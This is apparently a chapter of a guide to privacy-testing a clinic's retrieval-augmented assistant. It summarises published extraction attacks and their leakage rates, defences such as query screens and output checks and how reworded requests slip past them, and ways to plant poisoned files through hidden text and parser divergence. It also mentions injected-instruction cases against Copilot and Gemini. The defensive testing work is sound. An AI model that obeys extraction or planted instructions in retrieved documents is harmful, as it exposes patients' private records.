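An attacker can extract personal data without retrieving the whole corpus. Someone who knows a patient's name can ask for that patient's diagnosis or next appointment. The tester should supply only the name and count any other planted detail in the response as a leak.

Refusals can also reveal personal data. If the assistant declines to discuss one woman's diagnosis but replies that it has no information about another, it has confirmed that the first is a patient. To test for this, the team can ask about 30 patients whose records it planted in the corpus and 30 invented people who aren't in it, then check whether a colleague can tell from the replies which group each person belongs to.

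Other attackers want one kind of detail about as many people as possible. Zeng and colleagues used anchors resembling the words that usually come before a phone number or an email address. With Llama-2-13B, 250 such queries produced 256 personal details from the company emails, although the model repeated only 100 distinct excerpts. One email signature can contain several details, so a count of leaked excerpts may understate the harm. In the medical version of the test, the count may overstate it. GPT-3.5 repeated 148 conversations about the diseases requested, but a conversation counted even if nothing in it identified the patient.

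#### Joining harmless answers

The hardest case to test is a set of replies that are each harmless. Suppose the clinic has 3,000 patients. In one session, the assistant mentions that the patient booked for 7:40 on Thursday has epilepsy. In another, it explains that the 7:40 appointment is early because the patient drives a school bus. Neither reply contains a name. If one patient in 100 has epilepsy and one in 150 drives a school bus, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of patients with both is

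3,000 × 1/100 × 1/150 = 0.2

The clinic probably has no other patient who is a bus driver with epilepsy, and anyone at the bus company could work out who it is. The appointment time shows that the two replies concern the same person. Without it, the attacker would know only that one reply concerns someone with epilepsy and the other a bus driver, who might be different people.

A filter that checks one reply at a time can't detect when facts from several sessions together identify a patient. The testers need to collect the facts from all sessions, group those that share a link such as a time or a case number, and count how many invented patients match each group. If only one matches, those facts identify that patient. The testers should count matches among all the invented patients in the staging copy, not just the 200 planted ones, because details that fit only one planted patient might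 fit several people in the full corpus.

### Telling records from the model's own knowledge

A reply often mixes text from the corpus with things the model learned in training. An attacker who reads that a patient has joint pain at night may not know whether this describes a real person or arthritis in general. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated corpus text from the model's general knowledge by sending the same query to an ordinary language model without the corpus (*Fine-Grained Privacy Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems by Exploiting Knowledge Asymmetry*).

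Their program splits both replies into sentences and embeds them. Each sentence i in the RAG system's reply gets the score

S_i = max_j cos(v_i, u_j)

where v_i is its embedding and the u_j are the embeddings of the ordinary model's sentences. A low score means that the ordinary model produced nothing similar, so the sentence probably came from the corpus. Cosine similarity treats "this drug is safe" and "this drug is unsafe" as nearly the same, so a further model checks whether the closest pair agree or contradict each other and raises or lowers the score. A small neural network then sorts the sentences.

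Chen and colleagues sent 30 queries to each of three corpora. With Llama-3.1-8B, the program found 93.55% of the corpus sentences in replies about medical conversations, 95.65% for company emails and 80% for a mixed-subject corpus. When GPT-4o compared the two replies, the figures were 65%, 61% and 60%. The medical figure fell to 55% when the team removed the part of the query that asked for retrieved context.

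These percentages measure how well the program sorted sentences that had already leaked, not how much of the corpus leaked. Chen and colleagues call any sentence from the corpus "private", even a harmless one. The test sets also appear to be small, since 29 out of 31 gives 93.55%. Training the program requires labeling sentences by comparing them with the retrieved chunks. An outside attacker can't see those chunks, so they would have to train the program on a system of their own.

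The clinic's testers can see the chunks, so for most purposes they can compare a reply with its sources directly. The method is more useful as a warning that a clinic can't rely on fiction and general advice to disguise the real records in a reply.

### ALDEN

*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, May 2026) combines several of the earlier ideas and measures personal data separately. An attacker who knew which topics fill the corpus could divide the queries accordingly, so the program estimates the mix of topics as it runs. It extracts keywords from the stolen text, groups similar ones, and weights each topic by its group's share of the keywords. It lowers the weight of topics it has visited often, because otherwise it would keep querying the topics it found first.

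For the next query, the program picks the heaviest topic and several others that lie far apart in embedding space. A model writes a candidate question for each, and the program scores it:

score = w × (1 − J)

Here w is the combined weight of the question's topics, and J is its greatest overlap with any earlier question. The overlap between two questions is the number of topics they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, a question about diabetes with a weight of 0.4 and an overlap of 0.75 scores 0.1, while a question about asthma with a weight of 0.2 and no overlap scores 0.2. The program therefore chooses the asthma question and adds an extraction instruction to it.

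Lyu and colleagues sent 250 queries per attack with k = 3. These are the results with GPT-4 when the attacks targeted personal data:

| Corpus | Attack | Distinct chunks | Personal details | Queries that leaked any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Zeng and colleagues | 153 | 101 | 16.6% |
| Medical conversations | Pirates | 486 | 75 | 13.0% |
| Medical conversations | ALDEN | 636 | 530 | 91.9% |
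| Company emails | Zeng and colleagues | 131 | 251 | 27.0% |
| Company emails | Pirates | 609 | 324 | 30.6% |
| Company emails | ALDEN | 711 | 735 | 93.0% |

On the medical corpus, Pirates extracted three times as many chunks as the fixed list but fewer personal details. A tester who measures only the amount of text extracted could therefore choose the wrong attack for a privacy test. Pirates is unsurprisingly not the best attack for finding phone numbers, because Di Maio and colleagues designed it to cover a corpus.

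Both of ALDEN's main ideas helped it extract personal data. With Llama-2-7B on the medical corpus, it extracted 131 personal details by only spreading out its queries, 251 by only estimating the topics, and 349 by doing both. Giving it the true topic distribution helped only slightly more, so better estimates wouldn't add much. Writing the 250 queries with a cheap commercial model cost about two cents.

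The comparison between attacks is more informative than the 91.9% figure. Counting repeats, Lyu and colleagues report 1,284 leaked chunks for ALDEN on the medical corpus, but 250 queries with k = 3 can return at most 750. Either some of the counted pieces were smaller than a retrieved chunk, or some queries were sent more than once. The target models were also already old in May 2026, and the standard systems had no built-in content filters.

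### Two runs at the clinic

For a targeted run, a tester logs in as a North receptionist and tries to get the records of 60 planted South patients, 12 for each position in a document. Each patient gets three queries in separate sessions:

- an ordinary receptionist's question that names the patient
- the same question with an extraction instruction
- a question that describes the referral without the name

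The tester also asks about 20 North patients. If the assistant can't answer those questions either, the search may be broken, and a clean result for South wouldn't show that its patients' data is protected.

Suppose the ordinary questions leak five South records, all from the 12 quoted emails, and the other 48 records stay hidden. If the extraction instruction leaks only the same five, the problem is that those records reached the prompt at all, not the model's tendency to copy, because ordinary questions worked just as well. The testers would check the permission labels on quoted emails before looking at the model's instructions.

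In an untargeted run, the tester starts with the public website and no names. The tester takes the first anchors from the clinic's published list of services, and a program chooses the rest from the replies, by keyword or with ALDEN's scoring. Suppose the budget is 250 queries, k is 5, and the 5,200 documents average four chunks each. The run can retrieve at most 1,250 of 20,800 chunks, or 6%. Finding no patient records in that sample is weak evidence about the other 94%, so the team also needs the targeted run.

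The log makes the untargeted run more informative because it shows whether any patient chunk entered a website visitor's prompt, which is a failure even if the model never repeats it. If the permission check works, the number of new chunks should level off once the program has collected the public pages. It can also level off because the program has run out of useful new queries, as happened with RAG-Thief at around 200 queries. The tester can tell which happened by checking how many public pages are still missing.

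Automation makes the stop rule harder to follow. A program that finds a real patient's name in a badly cleaned letter may use it as the next anchor within seconds. The program should compare each reply with the list of invented details before continuing, and pause so a person can review anything that isn't on the list. The model that writes the queries should run on the clinic's own machines, because otherwise the test would send extracted records to another company.

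### When a reply with personal data is legitimate

As with the personnel assistant, some users should get personal data, so a test that counts every name as a leak would fail a system that works correctly. This is a fair reason not to apply the published numbers directly, since in those experiments the attacker has no right to anything in the corpus and every copied record counts as a success.

The clinic needs to ask whether this user may read this record, and whether the request fits the purpose for which they have access:

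| User and request | May read the record? | Fits the purpose? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| North receptionist asks when a North patient on the phone is due | Yes | Yes | Correct answer |
| North receptionist asks the same about a South patient | No | Irrelevant | Leak |
| North receptionist asks for the addresses of all North patients with epilepsy, out of curiosity | Yes | No | Misuse |
| Website visitor asks for their own appointment | No, because they haven't logged in | Irrelevant | Leak |

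The last case is strict because the website cannot verify who is typing, so any answer available to the patient would also be available to the patient's ex-husband. This may seem harsh, since patients are entitled to know their own appointments.

Permission is easier to test than purpose, because the correct result depends only on the login and the record. The system can't determine why a receptionist wants an address, and a request for every patient with epilepsy might come from a nurse organising a vaccine campaign. The clinic therefore has to decide in advance which roles may ask for lists, how long those lists may be and which details they may contain. Testers can then check those limits, including whether a receptionist can assemble a prohibited list by asking for one patient at a time.

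## Measuring leakage and testing the filters against it

Studies of the attacks described so far measure success in chunks, excerpts, documents or personal details, so their results are hard to compare. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six attacks against the same systems and scored every run with the same rates. The clinic's testers can use those rates, but they need other counts to find out whether an attack exposed any patients.

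### Three rates

If a tester sends N queries and the system retrieves k chunks for each, it can retrieve at most k × N distinct chunks in total. C_i is the set of chunks the system retrieves for query i, and L_i is the subset that its reply reproduces.

trigger rate = (number of queries with at least one chunk in L_i) / N

retrieval coverage = |C_1 ∪ C_2 ∪ … ∪ C_N| / (k × N)

leakage rate = |L_1 ∪ L_2 ∪ … ∪ L_N| / (k × N)

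The ∪ signs merge the sets and the vertical bars count what is in them, so a chunk that several queries retrieve counts once. Here is a run of four queries with k = 3:

| Query | Chunks retrieved | Chunks reproduced in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| 2 | C, D, E | D |
| 3 | F, G, H | None |
| 4 | A, F, I | A, I |

Three of the four replies reproduce something, so the trigger rate is 75%. The queries retrieve nine distinct chunks out of a possible 12, so coverage is also 75%. Five distinct chunks leak, so the leakage rate, also out of 12, is 42%.

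Coverage is worth calculating, though only a tester with a full view can do it. If coverage of forbidden records is high and the trigger rate is low, those records are reaching the prompt, and only the model's behaviour or a filter is keeping them from the user.

The leakage rate is a share of what the queries could have returned, which can be much less than the whole corpus. Zhang and colleagues allowed 200 queries with five chunks each, or 1,000 chunks at most. A leakage rate of 83.2% on their collection of 577,401 company emails is therefore about 832 emails, or 0.14% of the corpus. But in a longer run of Pirates, the keyword attack, the share of the corpus covered rose from 30.4% after 500 queries to 83.7% after 6,000.

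### When a reply counts as a copy

Measuring leakage depends on deciding when a reply has reproduced a chunk. Zhang and colleagues use the recall version of ROUGE-L, which divides the number of words shared in the same order by the length of the chunk, and they count any score above 0.5 as a leak. They chose recall because the more common F-score also penalises long replies, so a long reply could score low even if it contained the whole chunk.

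The cutoff often makes little difference, because a model that copies at all tends to copy whole chunks. With o4-mini and a medical corpus, Pirates leaked 60.6% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 60.5% with 0.9. On the company emails, though, the same change cut the result for Zeng and colleagues' fixed list of anchors from 24.8% to 12.0%, so testers should report the cutoff they used.

Text overlap misses paraphrases and translations. The usual alternative is to embed the reply and the chunk and take their cosine similarity, which detects reworded passages. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) reports both kinds of score. But embedding similarity is insensitive to the details that identify people. "Mrs Brandt's knee operation is on 4 May" and "Mr Olsen's knee operation is on 9 June" have similar embeddings, and so may a referral letter and a page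 of general advice about knees.

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, also uses both. On a Vietnamese medical corpus, the attack DGEA, which explicitly asks for the source text, scored 99% for text overlap, while IKEA, which asks natural questions, scored 2%. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, which compares each copied passage with its own chunk but compares an IKEA answer with all the retrieved chunks joined together. A short answer can't overlap much with a text that long.

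Neither kind of score works well for a short private fact. Suppose a 120-word referral letter mentions epilepsy once. The reply "Yes, she has epilepsy" shares only a few words with the letter, so its recall is around 3% and it is not counted as a leak. Another reply that copies 70 words of letterhead and standard phrases has a recall of 58% and is counted as a leak, although it identifies nobody.

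### Counting patients and details

The planted records are meant to solve this problem. After each run, the clinic's testers should count how many planted patients had a forbidden detail exposed and how many distinct details came out. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (2025) uses a similar pair of measures, the share of outputs with at least one private item and the share of all private items that appear. Under the first measure alone, a reply with one address would count the same as a reply with fifty.

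When counting leaks, the clinic should exclude only details that the tester supplied, including in earlier turns of the same conversation. *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy* (2026), which tests for leaks of training data, excludes any item that was already in the model's input. In a RAG test, that rule would exclude every leak, because the retrieved records are part of the input.

Averages can also hide how many documents still expose someone. If a tool removes 95% of identifiers and its misses are independent, the chance that it removes all 20 identifiers from a letter is 0.95^20, or 36%, so nearly two in three such letters still leak something. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test of redaction in scanned pages, therefore counts a page as leaking if even one identifier remains, and reports a separate rate for the identifiers that matter most.

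Results should also be split by type of detail. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) planted one synthetic detail in each of 100 documents and protected the system with a filter that searched replies for the patterns of email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identity numbers. In English, the filter stopped all 60 details of those types, but 35 of the 40 names and postal addresses, which have no fixed pattern, leaked. The overall leakage rate of 35% describes neither group well.

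#### Weighting by sensitivity

An appointment time and a diagnosis shouldn't count equally. If n_t is the number of exposed details of type t and w_t is the weight for that type, then

weighted exposure = Σ (w_t × n_t)

Suppose the clinic tries a new filter and gets these results:

| Detail | Weight | Exposed without the filter | Exposed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 1 | 12 | 2 |
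| Unpaid bill | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Home address | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Diagnosis | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total details | | 25 | 13 |
| Weighted exposure | | 53 | 50 |

The filter has nearly halved the number of leaks and done almost nothing about the harm.

Rankings can reverse in the same way in real measurements. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (Das, Chintha and colleagues, 2026) measured how much personal data models repeated in their reasoning, the text that some models write before they answer. Personal data made up 12.1% of Phi-4's reasoning and 6.8% of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B's. Although Phi-4 leaked more text, its leaks were less harmful when weighted by sensitivity, scoring 0.030 against DeepSeek's 0.104.

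A team could choose weights that make its own filter look better, so the clinic's data protection officer should set them before the first run. The report should always give the unweighted counts too.

### Six attacks on the same systems

Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models, six of them in most detail, on four corpora: scientific, medical and financial documents, and the Enron company emails. They averaged the main results over three versions of the system, one with only a retriever, one with a reranker, and one that also rewrote the queries. The six attacks are Zeng and colleagues' fixed list, a version of Qi and colleagues' method with newly generated questions, DGEA, RAG-Thief, Pirates and IKEA. These are the leakage rates for the Enron emails:

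| Attack | Gemini-3-flash | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini | Qwen-3-8B | Qwen-3-235B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 72.3% | 69.5% | 20.7% | 10.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, new questions | 69.4% | 36.8% | 38.4% | 35.4% | 43.9% | 38.8% |
| DGEA | 11.2% | 16.5% | 13.3% | 12.4% | 13.3% | 8.1% |
| RAG-Thief | 44.4% | 3.3% | 28.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 64.4% |
| Pirates | 88.3% | 83.2% | 73.7% | 70.2% | 46.2% | 6.8% |
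| IKEA | 23.2% | 15.4% | 3.4% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 1.0% |

No attack was the most effective on every model. Pirates leaked the most from four of the models, but on DeepSeek-V3 it reached only 6.8%, while RAG-Thief reached 64.4%. On GPT-5.1, RAG-Thief was the least effective of the six attacks. A team that tested DeepSeek-V3 only with Pirates, or GPT-5.1 only with RAG-Thief, could have concluded that the model was nearly safe.

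Pirates did worse with DeepSeek-V3 because the model mostly didn't follow its extraction instruction. The trigger rate fell from 100% with Gemini-3-flash to 12.0% with DeepSeek-V3. Coverage fell less, from 88.4% to 75.4%, so Pirates was still finding plenty of new emails. DeepSeek-V3 followed RAG-Thief's extraction instruction in 97.3% of queries.

#### Multiplying the two rates

In most of these results, the leakage rate is close to the trigger rate times the coverage. This makes sense if a successful reply copies everything the query retrieved and successful queries find as many new chunks as the others. The fit is worse when either condition fails:

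| Attack, corpus and model | Trigger rate | Coverage | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirates, Enron emails, GPT-5.1 | 99.0% | 85.7% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| IKEA, financial, DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8% | 61.1% | 43.9% | 22.9% |
| RAG-Thief, scientific, GPT-5.1 | 13.0% | 33.7% | 4.4% | 9.9% |

In the IKEA case, about 144 successful queries leaked 229 distinct chunks, or 1.6 per query, although the average query retrieved about three new ones. The model probably copied some of the chunks and left out the rest. With RAG-Thief and GPT-5.1, about 26 successful queries leaked 99 chunks, or nearly four per query, although the average query retrieved fewer than two new ones. The few queries that worked seem to have been unusually productive. The product is a good way to locate a weakness, but the clinic should still measure the leakage rate itself.

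Zhang and colleagues also combined every attack's anchors with every other attack's extraction instruction, using Qwen-3-8B and the scientific corpus. With Pirates' anchors, coverage stayed between 62% and 64% whichever instruction they added. With the same anchors, leakage ranged from 29.8% with IKEA's instruction to 63.2% with RAG-Thief's, and was 56.3% with Pirates' own. So the published pairings aren't always the strongest, and if one instruction fails, a tester should try another with the same anchors.

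The two parts aren't completely independent. Coverage for the generated questions based on Qi and colleagues' method ranged from 18.5% to 48.1% depending on the instruction. That fits Zeng and colleagues' earlier finding that the instruction's wording also affects retrieval.

### Testing again after a model upgrade

Suppose the clinic replaces DeepSeek-V3 with Gemini-3-flash and its system behaves like the one with the Enron emails. RAG-Thief's leakage rate falls from 64.4% to 44.4%, but Pirates' rises from 6.8% to 88.3%. The clinic therefore needs to rerun several attacks after any change of model, including those that failed last time.

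Models that are better at following instructions may well be more likely to follow an attacker's. Zhang and colleagues compared trigger rates with scores on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and found a correlation of r = 0.578 (p = 0.039). Qi and colleagues' earlier results also suggest this link. But IFEval scores account for only about a third of the variation in trigger rates between models (r² = 0.33). o4-mini is one clear exception to the pattern. It scores higher on IFEval than GPT-5.1 (91.5 against 86.3), yet it leaked far less to Zeng and colleagues' attack on the emails. The clinic therefore can't use IFEval scores to decide whether to skip the retest.

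The KDD benchmark produced similar results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more retrieved text than two small open models, but only when the attack included an explicit request for it. Zhang and colleagues also found that systems whose answers stayed closer to the retrieved documents tended to leak more. Quality evaluations that give faithful answers higher scores may therefore favour models that leak more.

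Part of the retest can skip retrieval. With a fixed list of anchors, the retriever returns the same chunks whichever model writes the reply, so the team can save the assembled prompts from the last test and give them to the new model to measure its trigger rate. RAG-Thief and Pirates base each new query on the last reply, so the team has to rerun them from the start.

A single rerun may overstate or understate the change in leakage. Zhang and colleagues ran Pirates on the medical corpus at five temperature settings, which control how random a model's wording is. Leakage ranged from 39.4% to 56.5%, with no steady trend. That 17-point range is larger than many of the improvements a clinic might hope to see, though they describe the effect as small. The trigger rate barely moved, so most of the variation came from which chunks the attack happened to find. Several runs before and after the upgrade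 would show how much of a change is due to chance.

### Checking that a filter is running

Before attacking a filter, the team should confirm that it does something. In *Mind the Hook*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) examined the code of five defences they had built for a benchmark. Three of these added random noise to the retrieval scores and also had a step for changing the reply, but that step was an unfinished placeholder that returned the text unchanged.

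The usual scores wouldn't have shown this. An attack that guesses which documents are in the corpus scored 70.5 against the undefended system and between 41.5 and 59.3 against the three defences, where 50 is chance. But the number of names and email addresses in the replies stayed within 7% of the undefended system's. Reporting only the attack scores would have suggested that the defences improved privacy, even though the system leaked about as many names and email addresses as before.

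Planted markers gave a clearer result for another defence, which replaced names and email addresses with stand-ins. An attack recovered 53 of 150 planted email addresses from the undefended system and none from the protected one. For people's names, the scoring program reported a reduction of 100%, but Li and colleagues rightly don't count that as evidence. The program was set to ignore the stand-in names that the defence inserts, so that result was almost guaranteed.

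### Query screening

A query screen tries to recognise an attack before the model answers. In LeakDojo, a small commercial model labelled each query safe, unsafe or unknown, and the system removed the suspicious instructions and passed on the rest. Zhang and colleagues also tried two ready-made screens. Prompt Guard looks for injected instructions, while Llama Guard is a general content-safety model. The leakage rates below are for the financial corpus with DeepSeek-V3:

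| Attack | No filter | LeakDojo's screen | Prompt Guard | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 7.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, new questions | 57.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 56.8% |
| DGEA | 7.5% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| RAG-Thief | 30.3% | 2.0% | 1.2% | 30.8% |
| Pirates | 48.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 48.7% |
| IKEA | 13.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 13.5% |

LeakDojo's screen cut the number of chunks extracted by the strongest attack from about 575 to two. Llama Guard made almost no difference, presumably because a request for source text isn't harmful content in the ordinary sense. In *SNAPRAG* (2026), the same kind of guard lowered a newer attack's extraction rate by 0.3 to 17.8 percentage points on five RAG systems. A clinic that already has a content-safety filter shouldn't assume that the filter protects patient records.

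The dedicated screens' strong results depend on the attacks using explicit extraction instructions. Zhang and colleagues then replaced those instructions with less explicit requests. With LeakDojo's screen still on, the leakage rate for the strongest attack rose from 0.2% to 59.6%, slightly more than the original attack had achieved without a filter. The attack using Zeng and colleagues' anchors, which had leaked 7.3% without a filter, now leaked 59.0% with one. The first results measured how well the screen recognised familiar wording, and a team that relied on them would have badly overestimated its safety.

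Even a screen that works may not stop the system from retrieving private data. LeakDojo's screen forwards the cleaned query, so the system still searches the corpus. In one run with both the screen and an output check, the leakage rate was zero but coverage was 80.8%. At the clinic, the retrieved chunks could include patient records.

#### Other languages and false alarms

Patients at a clinic may write in several languages. Li and colleagues added a screen with English instructions to the filter that had let through most names and addresses, then tested the combination in five languages. None of the 40 details leaked in English, though by their calculation the true rate could still be as high as 6.3%. No details leaked in Chinese or German either, but three of 40 leaked in Arabic and seven of 40 in Swahili.

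One small model translated the queries, screened them and wrote the replies, so poor translation may explain much of this. The researchers suspect that translation removed the wording that made the queries look suspicious, while the retrieved documents still held enough information for the model to answer. Queries written by native speakers might do better or worse. The clinic should have people write test queries in the languages its patients use, rather than just translating the English ones.

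Attack results also don't show how often a screen blocks ordinary users' questions. A different model with the same instructions blocked 1,498 of Li and colleagues' 1,500 attack queries, but a screen that blocks everything would stop all 1,500. They did not measure a false-alarm rate, and they warn against recommending a screen whose false-alarm rate is unknown. The clinic's testers can estimate it by collecting a few hundred normal questions from receptionists and counting how many the screen blocks.

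### Why the benchmarks disagree about natural questions

LeakDojo's screen cut leakage under the IKEA attack from 13.6% to 0.3%. In the KDD benchmark, a screen blocked most queries from the other attacks but did almost nothing against IKEA. Both results are probably right, because the two teams tested different versions of the attack.

Wang and colleagues designed the IKEA attack without an extraction instruction. The KDD benchmark ran it that way, so its screen, which classified each query as malicious or not, had no instruction to flag. LeakDojo measures copied text, and natural questions rarely produce much of it, so Zhang and colleagues added an explicit instruction to make IKEA comparable with the other attacks. Their screen detected that instruction, so their figure is not evidence that a screen can stop natural questions.

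The KDD result also needs care. IKEA got past the screen, but its answers reproduced little of the source text, and an overlap score can't show whether they would expose a patient. The clinic can check by looking for planted details in the answers from its own runs without an instruction.

DGEA's results differ even more. In the KDD benchmark it had the best coverage of the six attacks:

| Attack | Coverage | Coverage when new queries must differ from earlier ones |
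|---|---|---|
| Random text | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Random tokens | 20.3% | 25.1% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 35.5% |
| CopyBreak, a later form of RAG-Thief | 26.5% | 27.7% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 71.8% |
| DGEA | 60.9% | 67.2% |

In LeakDojo's main comparison, which used no filters, DGEA's coverage was at most 17.1%. LeakDojo's retriever discarded chunks below a minimum similarity score, which hurts DGEA's unnatural queries more than most. The KDD team confirmed that DGEA works well only with the retriever's own embedding model, which LeakDojo's attacker doesn't know. So a poor result for DGEA may mean only that the tester guessed the wrong embedding model. Testers with a full view can look up the right one and should log that run separately.

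The right-hand column is useful for the clinic's own attacks. Steering each new query away from the earlier ones improved coverage for all six methods, and with that change random embeddings overtook DGEA. A simple attack that avoids repeating queries can be as thorough a test as a complicated one.

### Prohibitions in the system prompt

The easiest defence is to add a sentence to the operator's instructions telling the model not to reveal private or raw text from the documents. In the KDD benchmark, this reduced the amount of reproduced text and the share of successful queries for most attacks. IKEA was again the exception, because its questions did not look like requests for private text.

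A prohibition leaves the records in the prompt and relies on the model to follow one instruction over another. This works much better for some models than others. Das and colleagues gave models a long instruction never to repeat or even reason about personal data. The share of personal data in the models' reasoning fell from 12.1% to 2.5% for Phi-4 but rose slightly, from 6.8% to 7.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B.

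Das and colleagues used a second model as a judge, and its privacy score for DeepSeek nevertheless rose from 60 to 80 out of 100. The higher score may reflect something that the count missed, such as more careful refusals. But a clinic that relied on the judge would have reported a large improvement while the model repeated at least as much personal data as before. These figures are for reasoning rather than RAG replies, so they don't show how well a prohibition would work at the clinic. They are still a good reason to count planted details directly and to use a judge only for what a count can't detect.

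To test a prohibition, the clinic can send the same saved prompts with and without the extra sentence and compare the unfiltered replies. It should also repeat the receptionists' ordinary questions, because a model that takes the sentence too literally may refuse to tell a North receptionist when a North patient is due.

### Output checks

An output check compares the finished reply with the retrieved text and blocks the reply if the two are too similar. Zhang and colleagues set the limit at a ROUGE-L F-score of 0.5. Against the less explicit requests that had got past the screen, adding this check reduced the leakage rate from 59.6% to 26.5% of the possible chunks for the strongest attack, and from 52.0% to 30.0% for IKEA's anchors.

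The choice of F-score may be part of the reason. Suppose a reply copies five chunks of 100 words each, and the check compares it with one chunk at a time. Recall is 100% for every chunk, but each accounts for only a fifth of the reply, so precision is 20%. The F-score is

2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.33

which is under the limit, and the reply goes out with all five chunks. A check based on recall would block it. The clinic's testers can find out which kind they have by asking for one public page and then for several at once.

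Any overlap check treats text copied from a leave policy the same as text copied from a patient's letter. It will block a receptionist who legitimately asks for the exact wording of the fee schedule, but it will pass "Yes, she has epilepsy". Testers should therefore try both long quotations from public pages and short facts from planted records. If the check blocks the quotations and passes the facts, no cutoff is likely to fix it.

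Pattern-matching filters avoid the first problem and handle some details very well. In tests on a set of synthetic emails, one of the defences in *Mind the Hook* cut the number of email addresses in replies from 5.3 per run to zero, but the number of people's names rose from 4.0 to 6.2. The researchers don't claim that the filter caused the increase, but it didn't protect names, and at a clinic, leaking a surname next to a diagnosis is usually worse than leaking an email address.

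The planted markers can also serve as a filter. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses them as a live alarm, treating a marker that appears while the model generates its reply as a sign of extraction. This doesn't require a threshold for how much copying is too much. It works best against someone who copies whole chunks, and a short answer that includes the diagnosis but not the marker will not trigger it. If the clinic adopts such an alarm, its testers need a separate set of markers that aren't on the filter's list, or they will only be testing whether it detects the markers it was given.

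## Getting a planted document through collection and parsing

Unlike an extraction test, which uses the existing corpus, a poisoning test starts with a file that isn't in the corpus yet. The collector has to pick up the file, and the parser has to turn it into text that includes the attacker's words. The clinic's testers can check both steps before they ask the assistant any questions.

### Who can write to the corpus

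*DenialRAG* (2026), which describes poisoning with a single document, lists public and private routes into a corpus. Public routes include Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages, while private ones include company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from other organisations. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) adds emails and support tickets. For coding assistants, *ImportSnare* (2025) points to GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can upload or edit content.

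One planted document can be enough for an attack to succeed. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes two demonstrations by security companies. Zenity Labs got Microsoft 365 Copilot to repeat false facts from a single crafted document. Noma Security shared one Google Doc containing instructions, and Google's Gemini search then leaked months of private emails and documents.

The clinic's list of who can write to each source should also show who reviews new documents and how soon a search can find them:

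| Route | Who can write | Who reviews | Time until searchable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | All staff | Nobody | Overnight |
| Staff wiki | All staff | Practice manager, after publication | 1 hour |
| Support tickets | Anyone who fills in the web form | Nobody reads the text for accuracy | 15 minutes |
| Referral mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Receptionist opens each attachment | 10 minutes |
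| Patient upload page | Anyone with an appointment number | Virus scanner only | 10 minutes |
| Public health wiki | Anyone on the internet | Volunteers, after publication | Up to a week |

Testers should fill in the second column from the actual permissions, because a folder that only managers are supposed to edit may be open to everyone. For the last column, they can submit a harmless document through each route and search for it every few minutes.

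Testers should also record when a deleted document stops appearing in search results. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures a poisoned document's exposure from when a search can first return it until no search returns it. Suppose a false referral letter arrives at 9:00 and is searchable at 9:10. A receptionist deletes it at 14:00, but the index only drops deleted files at 2:00 the next morning. The exposure is 16 hours and 50 minutes, although the clinic might remember the incident as lasting five hours.

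The review column is the easiest to overrate. A receptionist who opens every attachment can still approve a poisoned one, because the indexed text may differ from what appears on the screen.

### When the page and the extracted text differ

When a person opens a file, Word or a PDF reader applies the formatting and draws a page. A parser usually skips the drawing and takes text from the file's internal structure. Parser divergence is any difference between the text on the page and the text the parser extracts. The parser may extract hidden text, drop visible text, or change a value or the order of the words.

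Research on attacking this step in RAG systems took shape in 2025 with *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, by Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues. They used Word, PDF and web files to test 19 techniques on five popular document loaders, the components that read files into a RAG system. The attacks worked in 74.4% of 357 scenarios, and also on complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM.

Some techniques add text that readers can't see, for example by making it transparent or shrinking it to almost no size. Others alter visible text. The code published with the study (Pajola, *PhantomText Toolkit*) can insert invisible characters into a word or swap its letters for lookalikes from another alphabet. The word looks normal on the page, but software processes it as a different string, so a search for it may fail. An attacker could use this to keep a genuine warning out of search results without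 deleting it.

#### Office files

In November 2026, Penghui Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, published tests of ten widely used text extractors. Li placed a unique string in each location where an Office file can hold text, ran the extractors and searched their output. In 31 kinds of location, at least one extractor's output differed from the page:

| Format | Hidden text extracted | Visible text dropped |
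|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 10 | 1 |
| Word | 4 | 8 |
| Excel | 5 | 3 |

None of the ten extractors matched the visible page in every case. Microsoft's markitdown extracted nine kinds of hidden PowerPoint content, including speaker notes and text placed outside the slide. Two common Word extractors, python-docx and unstructured, dropped six kinds of visible content, including headers, footers and footnotes. Missing content can cause harm even without an attacker. If a clinic's leaflet gives the maximum dose in the footer, the assistant may leave it out of an otherwise correct summary.

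Even text that is both visible and extracted can change during extraction. A spreadsheet cell formatted to show thousands can store 1,000,000 and display $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000. Four of the five PowerPoint extractors put text boxes in a different order from how a person would read them, and in one of Li's examples this reversed which party to a contract has to compensate the other. All six Word extractors joined neighbouring fragments of a word, so a hidden "un" in front of a visible "authorized" can come out as "unauthorized".

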